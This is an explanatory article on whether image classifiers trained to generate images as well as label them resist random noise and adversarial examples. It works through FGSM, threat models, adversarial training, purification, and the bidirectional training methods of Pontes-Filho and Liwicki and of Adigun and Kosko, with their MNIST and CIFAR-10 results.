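# Adversarial robustness of classifiers trained with generative or bidirectional objectives

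## Classifiers, generators, noise and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a label such as "cat" or "7". Around 2014, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a network mislabel an image with a change too small for a person to see. They called such inputs adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) traces the idea to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues got past linear spam filters by editing the text of e-mails, but the finding that such a small change could be enough was new.

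Many defences have followed, and one group changes what the network learns. An ordinary classifier learns only to tell labels apart. Some researchers have argued that it would better resist both random noise and adversarial examples if it also learned to produce the kind of images it labels. Pontes-Filho and Liwicki made this claim in 2018 for networks they trained in both directions, from image to label and from label to image.

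Most experiments on the question use two small datasets. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is a list of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, each 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers.

### Two ways to arrive at a label

A discriminative classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of each label y given the input x, and nothing about how inputs are distributed. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), how the inputs of each class are distributed, and gets the label from Bayes' rule. With two classes, cat and dog, the rule is

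p(cat|x) = p(x|cat) p(cat) / [ p(x|cat) p(cat) + p(x|dog) p(dog) ]

where p(cat) and p(dog) are the shares of cats and dogs among all images. If the shares are equal they cancel, and the label goes to the class under which the image is more probable. Say that p(x|cat) is 0.003 and p(x|dog) is 0.001. Then p(cat|x) is 0.75.

Some models fall between these definitions. The bidirectional networks of 2018, for example, classify images discriminatively but also learn to generate them with the same weights. Learning to generate affects the weights during training, but at test time the network labels an image with an ordinary forward pass, without computing p(x|y).

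### Why generating might help

A discriminative classifier has to give every input a label, even one that shows nothing. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fed 10,000 images of pure Gaussian noise to a network they had trained on MNIST. The network gave some digit a probability above one half for 98.35% of the images, and its average confidence on those images was 92.8%. A model that must account for every pixel ought to do better, since random noise is very improbable as a picture of any digit.

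The same reasoning applies to adversarial examples. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) argue in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* that if an attacker alters a picture of a cat until the classifier outputs "dog", then either the picture is ambiguous or a perfect generative model would assign it a much lower probability than ordinary pictures of dogs. This argument draws on the conjecture that the images of one class occupy only a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of possible pixel values, and that adversarial examples lie off it. Gilmer and colleagues challenged the conjecture in 2018 with an artificial task, distinguishing points on two spheres, in which a classifier can misclassify points that lie exactly on the surface.

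The argument also has a gap, because Bayes' rule compares the classes with one another and drops the information about how well any of them fits. If both densities in the example above were divided by a billion, the image would fit neither class, but p(cat|x) would still be 0.75. Using the dropped information requires an extra step, so Li and colleagues reject an input when its log p(x) falls below a threshold. The argument further assumes a good model of p(x|y), but real models only approximate this density, and an attacker can search for the inputs where the approximation is worst.

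The evidence is stronger for a weaker claim, that generative training changes which features a classifier relies on. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that generative classifiers were more accurate than discriminative ones on five datasets whose test images differ systematically from the training images, though no attacker chose the differences.

### What an attacker may do

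A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the classifier is robust against. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a threat model should cover the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. The goal is usually to get any wrong label, but sometimes a particular one. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and all the weights, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume a white-box attacker, following the cryptographic principle that security should not depend on keeping the design secret.

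A norm and a bound, ε, usually define what an attacker can do. The difference between the changed image and the original is δ, and the attacker may pick any δ whose norm is at most ε. The L-infinity norm of δ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the usual bounds are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. These bounds allow quite different changes. If all 3,072 values change by 8/255, the L2 norm of δ is 1.74, more than three times the L2 bound.

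Neither bound describes what a real attacker would do, and Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model highly limited. They defend it as a minimum, because a classifier that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

Studies then report clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test inputs that the classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy, the share that it still labels correctly under a stated attack. Robust accuracy is only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack, because a better attack, such as an adaptive one designed for the particular defence, may find errors that the first one missed.

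The simplest attack that makes use of the weights is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss, the quantity that training makes small, for a network with weights θ on an image x with correct label y. Training follows the gradient of J with respect to the weights, downwards. FGSM takes the gradient with respect to the image and goes upwards:

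x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The sign is +1 or −1 for each pixel (or, rarely, 0), so nearly every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The attack requires one gradient computation. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it raised the error rate of a maxout network (whose units each output the largest of several linear functions) to 89.4%. People can still read the digits at this ε because nearly all MNIST pixels are close to pure black or pure white. A later attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps of this kind within the same bound.

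Goodfellow and colleagues also used FGSM for an early test of whether being generative makes a classifier robust. They chose a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine because it classifies digits with the same model that describes their pixels, with no discriminative network on top. Its error on MNIST was 0.88% on clean images and 97.5% under FGSM with ε = 0.25, which was higher than the maxout network's error under the attack. They concluded that being generative is not enough by itself, though some other form of generative training might still help. The test covered only one model and one dataset. FGSM is a weak attack that takes a single gradient step, but this does not undermine the result, because a stronger attack could only do more damage.

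The defence that did help was adversarial training, that is, training on adversarial examples made afresh against the current model. In its general form it looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over δ within the bound of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the min-max formulation of adversarial training, the inner maximization finds the attack and the outer minimization trains the classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues approximated the inner maximization with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and gave clean and attacked images equal weight in the training loss. The error on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

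Adversarial training has since become the standard against which other defences are measured. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models from 2018 to 2024, under the L-infinity bound of 8/255. Their mean clean accuracy is 87.5%, and their mean robust accuracy is 53.4% under AutoAttack, a fixed battery of four attacks. The most robust model reaches 93.6% clean and 75.3% robust accuracy. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% clean accuracy, so the protection reduces accuracy on clean images. A robust accuracy of 100% is probably out of reach under this bound. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) predicts a plateau near 90%, and estimates about the same for people, because some of the attacked images no longer match their labels.

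### Random noise and the worst case

White noise is a random perturbation drawn independently for each pixel, without knowledge of the model. It tests a classifier much less severely than an attack of the same size, as a linear example shows. Suppose a classifier adds up the 784 pixel values of an MNIST image, each weighted by +1 or −1, and outputs "7" if the sum is above zero and "3" otherwise. Each pixel may change by 0.3.

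An attacker who wants to lower the score darkens every pixel with weight +1 and brightens every pixel with weight −1. Each change lowers the score by 0.3, so all 784 together lower it by 784 × 0.3 = 235.2. If a coin toss decides the direction for each pixel instead, most of the changes cancel. The shift in the score then has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, which is 1/28 of the worst-case shift.

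For an image of a 7 with a score of 50, noise changes the label only if it shifts the score by about six standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens roughly once in a billion draws. The attacker changes the label every time and needs only 0.064 per pixel, about a fifth of the allowance. Testing with more random draws would hardly reveal the problem. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure.

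The example ignores the fact that pixel values have to stay within a valid range. FGSM implementations clip them to that range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. On an all-black image with equally many weights of each sign, half of the attacker's pixel changes would be impossible, and the worst case would drop to 117.6. But clipping also halves the spread of the noise, to 4.2, so the ratio is still 28.

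That ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, or about 55 for the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a corresponding result for L2 distance. In d dimensions, a perturbation in a random direction must be longer than the shortest adversarial one by a factor on the order of √d to change the label. The proof covers linear classifiers and nonlinear ones whose decision boundaries, the surfaces where the label changes, are flat enough. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, found the same scaling for Gaussian noise and linear classifiers with random weights.

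Fawzi and colleagues also studied cases between the two extremes, in which the attacker searches for the worst perturbation inside a random subspace of m dimensions. The perturbation must then be √(d/m) times the minimum. If m is one hundredth of d, that is only ten times the minimum, which may still be invisible in a large photograph. Measurements on four deep networks, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the larger photograph collection ImageNet, were within about 10% of this prediction on average.

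Training on random noise barely changed the error under FGSM in an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues. As a control for adversarial training, they trained maxout networks on MNIST images with random noise of the same maximum size, ε, as the adversarial perturbations. The error was 86.2% when the noise moved each pixel by exactly ε up or down and 90.4% when it moved each pixel by a random amount of up to ε, compared with 89.4% for the network trained without noise. They also trained a network that gave no digit a probability above one half on images of pure noise, but a single gradient-sign step on such an image could still produce a confident label.

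A classifier that withstands every perturbation within a bound also withstands random ones within that bound, but resistance to random noise doesn't guarantee resistance to adversarial perturbations. Improvements against white noise and against attacks therefore need separate evidence.

### Purifiers and GANs

Generative models are also used in a defence called purification, in which a separate generative model cleans the image before an ordinary classifier, with no generative training, labels it. Defense-GAN and PixelDefend are early examples. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model, a network that has learned to turn noise into images by removing a little of the noise at a time. DiffPure adds Gaussian noise to the incoming image and then runs the diffusion model to remove it. The amount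 of noise has to be moderate, because too little leaves the adversarial perturbation in place and too much destroys the object in the picture.

A purifier g only needs to make the classifier c give the same prediction as it does on the original image x. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) writes this as c(g(x + δ)) = c(x), where δ is the perturbation. The cleaned image need not equal the original, and in practice it seldom does. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that purifiers mostly smooth or redirect the perturbation.

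Purification is practical because it works with existing classifiers and does not need to anticipate the attack. Nie and colleagues reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 up to 5.44 percentage points above that of adversarial training. However, *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites two later re-evaluations of diffusion purifiers, which measured robust accuracy at 46.84% and 45.83% and concluded that the original gains were overestimated. Purification also uses two models, whereas a generative classifier uses one model to both generate and classify. Li and colleagues point out that a separate generator and a discriminative classifier can rely on very different features, so the generator may miss exactly the changes that mislead the classifier.

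The name "generative adversarial network", or GAN, causes a different confusion. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator turns random vectors into images, and the discriminator learns to tell these images from real training images, while the generator learns to make that harder. "Adversarial" refers to this contest. The generator does not start from an existing image or keep within a bound ε, and a good generated 7 should look like a 7 to people and classifiers alike. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, still mixes up the two meanings when it describes GANs as models that "generate adversarial examples", presumably because the generator's images are meant to deceive the discriminator.

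A GAN can be part of a defence. Defense-GAN uses one to purify inputs before they are classified. In the 2018 bidirectional study, one of the two methods, the hybrid adversarial network, trains the generating direction as the generator of a GAN. Despite its name, this method does not train on adversarial examples.

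## How one network is trained in both directions

A network that maps images to labels can also run in reverse, from labels to images. Ordinary training does not use the reverse output, which usually does not look like anything recognizable. Pontes-Filho and Liwicki (2018), in *Bidirectional Learning for Robust Neural Networks*, trained the reverse direction too because they wanted a classifier whose outputs become active only for real images.

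### Bidirectional propagation of errors

One of their small networks for MNIST has 784 inputs, 16 hidden units and 10 outputs. Let W₁ be the 16 × 784 matrix of weights between pixels and hidden units, and W₂ the 10 × 16 matrix between hidden units and outputs. The forward direction computes

h = f(W₁x + b₁), s = W₂h + b₂

where f is the activation function of the hidden units, b₁ and b₂ are biases (constants added to each unit's input), and s contains one score per digit. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The backward direction starts from the label vector y, which has a 1 in the position of the correct digit and 0 elsewhere, and computes an image x′:

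h′ = f(W₂ᵀy + c₁), x′ = g(W₁ᵀh′ + c₂)

The superscript T means that the matrix is transposed, so its rows and columns are swapped. The weight that connects pixel 300 to hidden unit 5 in one direction therefore connects hidden unit 5 to pixel 300 in the other. Both directions use the same 12,704 weights, but each has its own biases, 26 forwards and 800 backwards. Pontes-Filho and Liwicki also trained versions without any biases.

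The two directions share weights because a weight has a sensible meaning in both. A positive weight makes a pixel white when the network generates an image and responds to a white pixel when it classifies one. Negative weights do the same for black. Convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image, also have a transposed form, where each filter draws the patch it would otherwise detect.

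Each training iteration takes a batch of 100 images with their labels. The network first maps the images to labels, and its weights are adjusted using backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. The network then maps the same labels to images, and the same weights are adjusted again by backpropagation from the errors in the pixels. The order of the two steps can be swapped. The paper does not state the loss for the second step. The rest of this section assumes it is the squared difference between the generated image x′ and the original image x, which is the natural choice.

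Bidirectional propagation of errors alternates between generating and classifying at every batch. An older method, the deep belief network, first learns to reconstruct its inputs layer by layer and only afterwards trains as a classifier, so the second phase can undo the first. Some older autoencoders use the same weights to compress an image and to reconstruct it, but they involve no labels. Pontes-Filho and Liwicki also tried a schedule closer to the deep belief network's, with bidirectional learning for the first half of the iterations and ordinary backpropagation for the second.

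### The Hebbian argument

The motivation came from neuroscience. Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that the connection between two neurons strengthens when they are active together. In some real neurons, the outgoing signal also travels back into the dendrites, where inputs arrive, and helps regulate how the connections change. Pontes-Filho and Liwicki interpret this as a neuron "copying" the input that made it fire. For inhibitory connections, they invoke the opposite rule, anti-Hebbian learning, in which a negative weight becomes stronger when its input is inactive.

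They support the idea with a perceptron, a single artificial neuron. Its weights w are all +1 or −1, with at least one +1, and its inputs are 0 or 1. It has no bias, and its threshold function f outputs 1 if the weighted sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. The input that excites it most, x̂, is 1 wherever the weight is +1 and 0 wherever the weight is −1. If the perceptron's output goes back through the same weights and the same threshold, the result is x̂ again:

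x̂ = f(wᵀ · f(w · x̂))

For example, if w = (1, −1, 1), then x̂ is (1, 0, 1). The weighted sum is 2, so the perceptron outputs 1. Sending that 1 back through the weights gives (1, −1, 1), which the threshold turns into (1, 0, 1).

The equation is correct, but it covers only one input, which isn't enough to support the argument. The same perceptron also fires for (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), and in each case the backward pass returns (1, 0, 1). So the perceptron has a template, but an input can make it fire without matching that template. Comparing the input with the returned template would show that (1, 1, 1) is a poor match, but the bidirectional classifier doesn't make this comparison when it labels an image.

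Pontes-Filho and Liwicki acknowledge that the equation is only approximate when a network has several layers or other activation functions, and they say that bidirectional learning then forces the two sides to agree. "Encourages" would be more accurate, because the backward step starts from the correct label rather than the network's own output, so it trains the round trip only to the extent that the network already classifies correctly. Also, thousands of different images of sevens have the same label vector, so no network of this kind can map that vector back to each original image.

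### Hybrid adversarial networks

In bidirectional propagation of errors, the generating direction receives one constant input per class, so it can produce only ten images, one for each digit, and cannot learn how images of the same digit differ. The second method addresses this problem.

A hybrid adversarial network (HAN) replaces the label with a vector z of random numbers, and the comparison with a particular training image with a GAN's discriminator. It has three parts:

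- The classifier C maps images to labels.
- The generator G is C run backwards, with transposed weights, and maps z to an image.
- The discriminator D is a separate network, as in any GAN.

Each iteration trains C on labelled images in the usual way, then D, then G. G and C share weights, so training G also changes C. Pontes-Filho and Liwicki hoped this would produce neurons that respond to realistic-looking images. They trained HANs for 500,000 iterations, ten times as many as for the first method, because adversarial training between G and D takes longer to converge.

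The vector z enters the network where the class scores come out, so it has one entry per class. That makes ten entries for both MNIST and CIFAR-10, which is few for a GAN. Nothing in the G step links an entry of z to a particular class, such as the third entry to the digit 2. The generator learns to produce plausible images in general, which corresponds to p(x), rather than images of a requested class, which would correspond to p(x|y). The HAN therefore does not model the quantity that a generative classifier uses in Bayes' rule, although Pontes-Filho and Liwicki describe their aim as making a network behave like such a classifier.

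### Bidirectional backpropagation

Adigun and Kosko had already derived an algorithm for training one network in both directions in their 2016 paper, *Bidirectional representation and backpropagation learning*. The 2018 preprint of *Bidirectional Learning for Robust Neural Networks* calls both of its methods novel. The conference version (Pontes-Filho and Liwicki, 2019) uses that word only for the HAN and describes the two techniques as independently introduced.

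Adigun and Kosko started from the bidirectional associative memory, which Kosko had introduced in the 1980s. It has two layers of neurons and one weight matrix M. A signal passes forwards through M and backwards through Mᵀ repeatedly until the activity patterns in the two layers stop changing. With threshold neurons they always do, whatever the matrix. The early memories had no hidden neurons and learned without labels, by Hebbian or competitive rules, as Kosko (2021) recounts in *Bidirectional Associative Memories*. Bidirectional backpropagation adds hidden layers and supervised training.

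With hidden layers, the memory is no longer guaranteed to be stable. Adigun and Kosko (2019), in *Noise-boosted bidirectional backpropagation and adversarial learning*, tested untrained networks with random weights. Those without hidden neurons always settled, but with 100 neurons at each end and 200 hidden neurons between them, at most 2% did. Trained classifiers could also lose accuracy if signals went back and forth for long. A CIFAR-10 network with four hidden layers fell from 50.4% accuracy on the first forward pass to 27.8% after 100 sweeps, although a similar network on MNIST lost only 0.3 percentage points. Adigun and Kosko therefore use a single pass in each direction in their main experiments.

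The two directions also interfere during training. Adigun and Kosko (2020), in *Bidirectional Backpropagation*, trained networks with 100 hidden neurons to compute a permutation of 32 binary patterns and its inverse. Training only forwards left the backward error high, and training only backwards left the forward error high. Their solution is to give each direction its own error function and to reduce the sum of the two. In terms of probability, the algorithm looks for the weights Θ that maximise

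p(y|x, Θ) · p(x|y, Θ)

For a classifier, taking the negative logarithm and dropping a constant gives

E(Θ) = −Σₖ yₖ log aₖ + ½ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where aₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k. The first term is cross-entropy, the usual loss of a classifier. The second is squared error over the pixels, which follows from modelling p(x|y) as a Gaussian distribution centred on the generated image x′. Adigun and Kosko call the product a joint likelihood, but it is not the probability of image and label together, which would be p(y|x) · p(x). Nor do the two terms have comparable sizes. A classifier that guesses evenly among ten classes has a cross-entropy of about 2.3, whereas the second term adds up errors over hundreds or thousands of pixels and can easily dominate.

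When an input has several correct answers, a network that must give only one and is trained to minimize squared error does best by giving their average. Adigun and Kosko show this with the function y = sin x for x between −π and π. Both π/6 and 5π/6 give y = 0.5, and their network, run backwards from 0.5, returned roughly the midpoint, π/2. That answer is wrong, because the sine of π/2 is 1. The same can happen with images, since an average of many horse images may not look like any horse.

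In image classifiers, too, Adigun and Kosko found that the backward pass estimates the average image of a class, its centroid. After ordinary training on CIFAR-10, both a fully connected network with seven hidden layers and a convolutional network produced shapeless backward images. After bidirectional training (with the added noise described below), the images closely matched the class centroids. This is partly because their algorithm uses one target per class, the training image closest to the centroid, rather than comparing x′ with each training image in turn. Their setup differs from that of Pontes-Filho and Liwicki in this choice of target and in the hidden biases, which are the same for both directions in the derivation of the algorithm.

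The noise in the title of the 2019 paper has nothing to do with noisy test images. Adigun and Kosko add random numbers to the targets during training, and keep only the draws that make the target more probable under the current network. For a backward target t, the condition on the noise n is

nᵀ(2t − 2x′ + n) ≤ 0

which is equivalent to ‖t + n − x′‖ ≤ ‖t − x′‖. The noise must not move the target further from the image that the network already generates.

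Most of the gain in accuracy came from this noise. The convolutional network classified 76.1% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly after ordinary training, 76.4% after bidirectional training and 78.6% after bidirectional training with noise. Across four fully connected networks, bidirectional training without noise changed accuracy by −0.2 to +1.3 percentage points, and the tables do not show how much repeated runs varied. The selected noise also sped up training, by 24% for the convolutional network and by 28% to 40% for the fully connected ones.

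"Adversarial learning" in the title refers to GANs. Adigun and Kosko train the discriminator in both directions and leave the generator unidirectional. In a HAN, by contrast, the generator shares its weights with a classifier and the discriminator is the ordinary network. On MNIST, the bidirectional discriminator raised the inception score, a measure of how recognisable and varied generated images are, from 3.96 to 6.66. It also largely prevented mode collapse, in which a generator keeps producing the same image. In a Wasserstein GAN, a variant that seldom collapses, the score rose only from 7.67 to 7.75. None of the classifier or GAN experiments include adversarial examples in the sense of Szegedy and colleagues, so the paper provides no evidence for or against robustness to attacks.

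They leave the generator alone because, they argue, a second objective restricts the search, so the best generator under both objectives cannot beat the best generator under the first alone. By the same reasoning, a backward loss cannot lower the smallest forward loss that a classifier could reach on its training images. If it helps, it must lead to weights that work better on other images, whether new or attacked. *Bayesian Bidirectional Backpropagation Learning* (Adigun and Kosko, 2021) reports that a Bayesian version of the algorithm also improves classifier performance.

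### What the backward loss does to the weights

The effect on the weights can be worked out exactly for a network without hidden layers. Such a network has one weight vector wₖ per class, with one weight for each pixel, and its score for class k is wₖ · x. If there are no biases and the backward output is linear, the backward pass from label k multiplies Wᵀ by a one-hot vector, which gives wₖ. The image generated for the digit 7 is therefore the weight vector for 7.

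The backward loss adds up ½‖x − wₖ‖² over all training images x of each class k. Each weight vector appears only in the terms of its own class, so the classes separate. If class k has Nₖ images with mean μₖ, then

Σ ‖x − wₖ‖² = Σ ‖x − μₖ‖² + Nₖ‖wₖ − μₖ‖²

where the sums run over the images of class k. Only the last term depends on the weights, and it is zero exactly when wₖ = μₖ. Taken alone, the backward loss therefore has a single minimum, at which each weight vector equals the mean image of its class. Added to the forward loss, it works like weight decay, the common practice of pulling weights towards zero, except that it pulls each weight vector towards a picture.

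The update for a single training image is just as simple. With step size η, the backward step changes the weights of the correct class to

wₖ ← (1 − η)wₖ + ηx

so the weights move a fraction η of the way towards the image. In this special case the backward step really does copy the input into the weights, as the Hebbian argument suggests.

At the minimum the classifier matches templates, because it compares the input with ten average digits and chooses the one with the largest score μₖ · x. Without biases, though, this favours bright templates. Take two classes with three-pixel means (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0). The input (1, 0, 0) is identical to the second mean, but it scores 1 for both classes. The distance between the input and a template satisfies

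‖x − μₖ‖² = ‖x‖² − 2(μₖ · x − ½‖μₖ‖²)

so the nearest template is the one with the largest μₖ · x − ½‖μₖ‖². A forward bias of −½‖μₖ‖² corrects the scores in the example to −0.5 and 0.5. With this bias the network is a true generative classifier, since Bayes' rule gives the same result if all classes are equally common and the images of each class follow a Gaussian distribution around its mean, with variance 1 in every pixel. As a description of handwriting that is very crude, and the forward loss pulls the weights away from it, towards whatever separates the classes best.

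The pull towards the mean may help against attacks. If each pixel can change by up to ε, an attacker can shift the difference between two classes' scores by ε times the sum, over all pixels, of the absolute difference between the two classes' weights. Pixels in the corners of MNIST images are always 0 (black). The forward gradient for a weight is proportional to its pixel value, so ordinary training leaves these pixels' weights at their random starting values. The weights have no effect on clean images, but an attacker can exploit them by brightening the pixels. The backward loss moves these weights to the class mean, which is 0 for every class, so brightening the pixels no longer helps the attacker.

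The details depend on the activation function that produces the pixels. If it is a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, the sigmoid of the weight should equal the mean. The weight for a pixel that is always black then keeps falling and never reaches a minimum. Pontes-Filho and Liwicki describe strongly negative weights around the border in their linear MNIST network after half bidirectional and half ordinary training, and they write that its weights otherwise resemble those from ordinary backpropagation. The derivation explains both observations, since the second, ordinary half of training can change the weights in the middle of the image but not those of pixels that stay black.

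### With hidden layers

The argument would still hold if the hidden units were linear. The network would multiply the image by W₂W₁ in the forward direction and the label by the transpose of W₂W₁ in the backward direction, and the rows of W₂W₁ would serve as the weight vectors. With ten or more hidden units, every row could reach its class mean.

This connection no longer holds when the hidden units are nonlinear. Minimizing the backward loss still moves the ten generated images toward the ten class means, but these images depend on the hidden activity that the labels produce, which can differ greatly from the hidden activity that real images produce and that the classifier uses. If the hidden units are rectified (they output zero for any negative input) and the network has no biases, a hidden unit with negative weights to all ten outputs will output zero for every label in the backward pass,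 so the backward loss does not constrain its weights to the pixels. In the forward pass, the same unit can be active and lower one digit's score more than another's, which an attacker can exploit.

Even for units that do take part, the loss leaves the weights mostly unconstrained. The deepest fully connected network of Pontes-Filho and Liwicki has 200 units in its first hidden layer, so a corner pixel has 200 weights instead of the ten in the linear network. With a linear output, no bias and any given hidden activity, keeping that pixel black in all ten generated images imposes ten equations on these weights, one per class. The weights can therefore change along at least 190 independent directions without affecting the generated images. The random starting values can persist along these directions, where an attacker can still exploit them.

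A HAN imposes more conditions, since each new random vector produces a different pattern of hidden activity. But its generator isn't trained to minimize squared error against a target image, so the class-mean result does not apply to it, even without hidden layers. Its final weights depend on what the discriminator has learned to detect.

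## The 2018 experiments, architecture by architecture

Pontes-Filho and Liwicki tried their two methods on seven network designs. They used bidirectional propagation of errors on five: a network with no hidden layer, fully connected networks with one hidden layer (16 units), two hidden layers, and four hidden layers (200, 100, 60 and 30 units), and a small convolutional network. They trained the other two as HANs: one with a single hidden layer of 128 units, and one with two convolutional layers and an architecture taken from InfoGAN, an earlier GAN. Each design had one version with biases and one without.

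Each version was trained in three ways: with ordinary backpropagation, with bidirectional learning for the first half of the iterations and ordinary backpropagation for the rest ("half-and-half" below), and with bidirectional learning throughout. The ordinary networks are the controls, since they have the same architecture but were not trained to generate. None of the networks was trained on adversarial examples. Pontes-Filho and Liwicki regard this as an advantage, because a network trained on examples from one attack may overfit to that attack.

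Pontes-Filho and Liwicki used only one attack, FGSM, which is weak and single-step. They set ε to 0.3 on MNIST and to 0.03 on CIFAR-10, which is just below the usual 8/255. Pixel values stayed between 0 and 1. They also measured accuracy on test images with 10% white noise added and recorded how strongly the networks responded to images of pure white noise.

### Accuracy under FGSM

These are the published accuracies for bidirectional propagation of errors, in per cent. All four networks lack biases.

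| Dataset and network | Training | Clean | 10% noise | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no hidden layer | Ordinary | 92.73 | 71.38 | 4.17 |
| | Half-and-half | 92.65 | 32.16 | 4.50 |
| | Bidirectional | 87.81 | 64.19 | 60.14 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | Ordinary | 94.56 | 65.02 | 3.18 |
| | Half-and-half | 93.38 | 38.07 | 6.00 |
| | Bidirectional | 90.50 | 51.48 | 8.14 |
| CIFAR-10, no hidden layer | Ordinary | 37.69 | 37.30 | 18.53 |
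| | Half-and-half | 37.40 | 36.78 | 18.82 |
| | Bidirectional | 32.11 | 32.03 | 27.11 |
| CIFAR-10, four hidden layers | Ordinary | 42.08 | 41.37 | 35.10 |
| | Half-and-half | 44.33 | 43.34 | 36.58 |
| | Bidirectional | 43.14 | 42.83 | 35.96 |

The largest gain is in the MNIST network with no hidden layer, where accuracy under FGSM rose from 4.17% to 60.14%, while clean accuracy fell by about five points. Pontes-Filho and Liwicki explain the gain with pictures of the weights. After ordinary training, the weights for each digit look like noise with a faint digit in it. The weights for the digit 2 include large positive values on the right of the image, away from the most important white pixels of a 2, so brightening that area can turn another digit into a "2". After bidirectional training, the weights look like digits, and on some test images FGSM seems to draw a different number. This agrees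 with the result for linear networks in the previous section, where the backward loss pulls each weight vector towards the mean image of its class.

For this network, the accuracy under the worst possible attack could be calculated exactly. The score of a wrong class k exceeds the score of the correct class y by (wₖ − w_y) · x. An attacker who wants the label k should therefore brighten every pixel for which wₖ has the larger weight and darken every pixel for which w_y does, as far as ε and the valid range allow. Trying this for all nine wrong classes finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. FGSM instead makes one attempt, along the sign of

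Σₖ pₖ (wₖ − w_y)

where pₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k. This direction mixes the nine attacks and may miss the one that would have worked. The true worst-case accuracy is therefore at most 60.14%, and nobody has published the exact figure.

Adding one hidden layer removed most of the benefit. With 16 hidden units, the same method on the same dataset raised FGSM accuracy only from 3.18% to 8.14%, still below the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. One would expect this if the linear network's robustness came from tying the weights directly to the class means, since nonlinear hidden units break that tie.

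On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the network with no hidden layer rose from 18.53% to 27.11% under FGSM, but its clean accuracy fell by 5.6 points. As on MNIST, its weights became smooth and recognisable. The weights for aeroplanes and ships had high values in the blue channel, presumably because of the sky and the sea. This shows that a generative objective can teach a classifier to rely on the background, though the resulting template may still be sensible.

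The CIFAR-10 network with four hidden layers is the only one in the tables whose clean accuracy improved, by 2.25 points with half-and-half training. Its FGSM accuracy also rose, by 1.48 points, but the network did not become noticeably more robust relative to its clean accuracy. FGSM accuracy was between 82.5% and 83.4% of clean accuracy under all three schedules.

The HAN results are for the convolutional network:

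| Dataset and network | Training | Clean | 10% noise | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, with biases | Ordinary | 99.25 | 99.13 | 4.77 |
| | Half-and-half | 98.54 | 97.83 | 93.75 |
| | Bidirectional | 98.23 | 96.96 | 90.84 |
| MNIST, no biases | Ordinary | 99.21 | 99.06 | 5.08 |
| | Half-and-half | 98.49 | 97.68 | 95.92 |
| | Bidirectional | 98.29 | 94.91 | 95.66 |
| CIFAR-10, with biases | Ordinary | 71.01 | 69.73 | 16.10 |
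| | Half-and-half | 57.40 | 56.45 | 25.80 |
| | Bidirectional | 56.50 | 54.29 | 24.45 |
| CIFAR-10, no biases | Ordinary | 71.34 | 70.67 | 17.33 |
| | Half-and-half | 54.19 | 53.10 | 33.66 |
| | Bidirectional | 42.64 | 41.14 | 19.81 |

In the study's headline result, the MNIST network without biases went from 5.08% to 95.92% accuracy under FGSM and lost less than one point of clean accuracy. The adversarially trained maxout network of Goodfellow and colleagues reached 82.1% at a smaller ε of 0.25, and the HAN, unlike that network, was not trained on FGSM images. Pontes-Filho and Liwicki call their result state of the art, although their tables include no other defence. A gain this large could mean that few adversarial examples remain within the bound, or only that the gradient no longer leads FGSM to them, and testing with FGSM alone cannot distinguish the two.

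MNIST also makes such a result easier to reach, because a change of 0.3 leaves its nearly black pixels below 0.5 and its nearly white ones above. A network that treated each pixel as either black or white would be hard to attack at this ε, even if it hadn't learned what digits look like. Colour photographs don't have this gap between dark and light pixel values.

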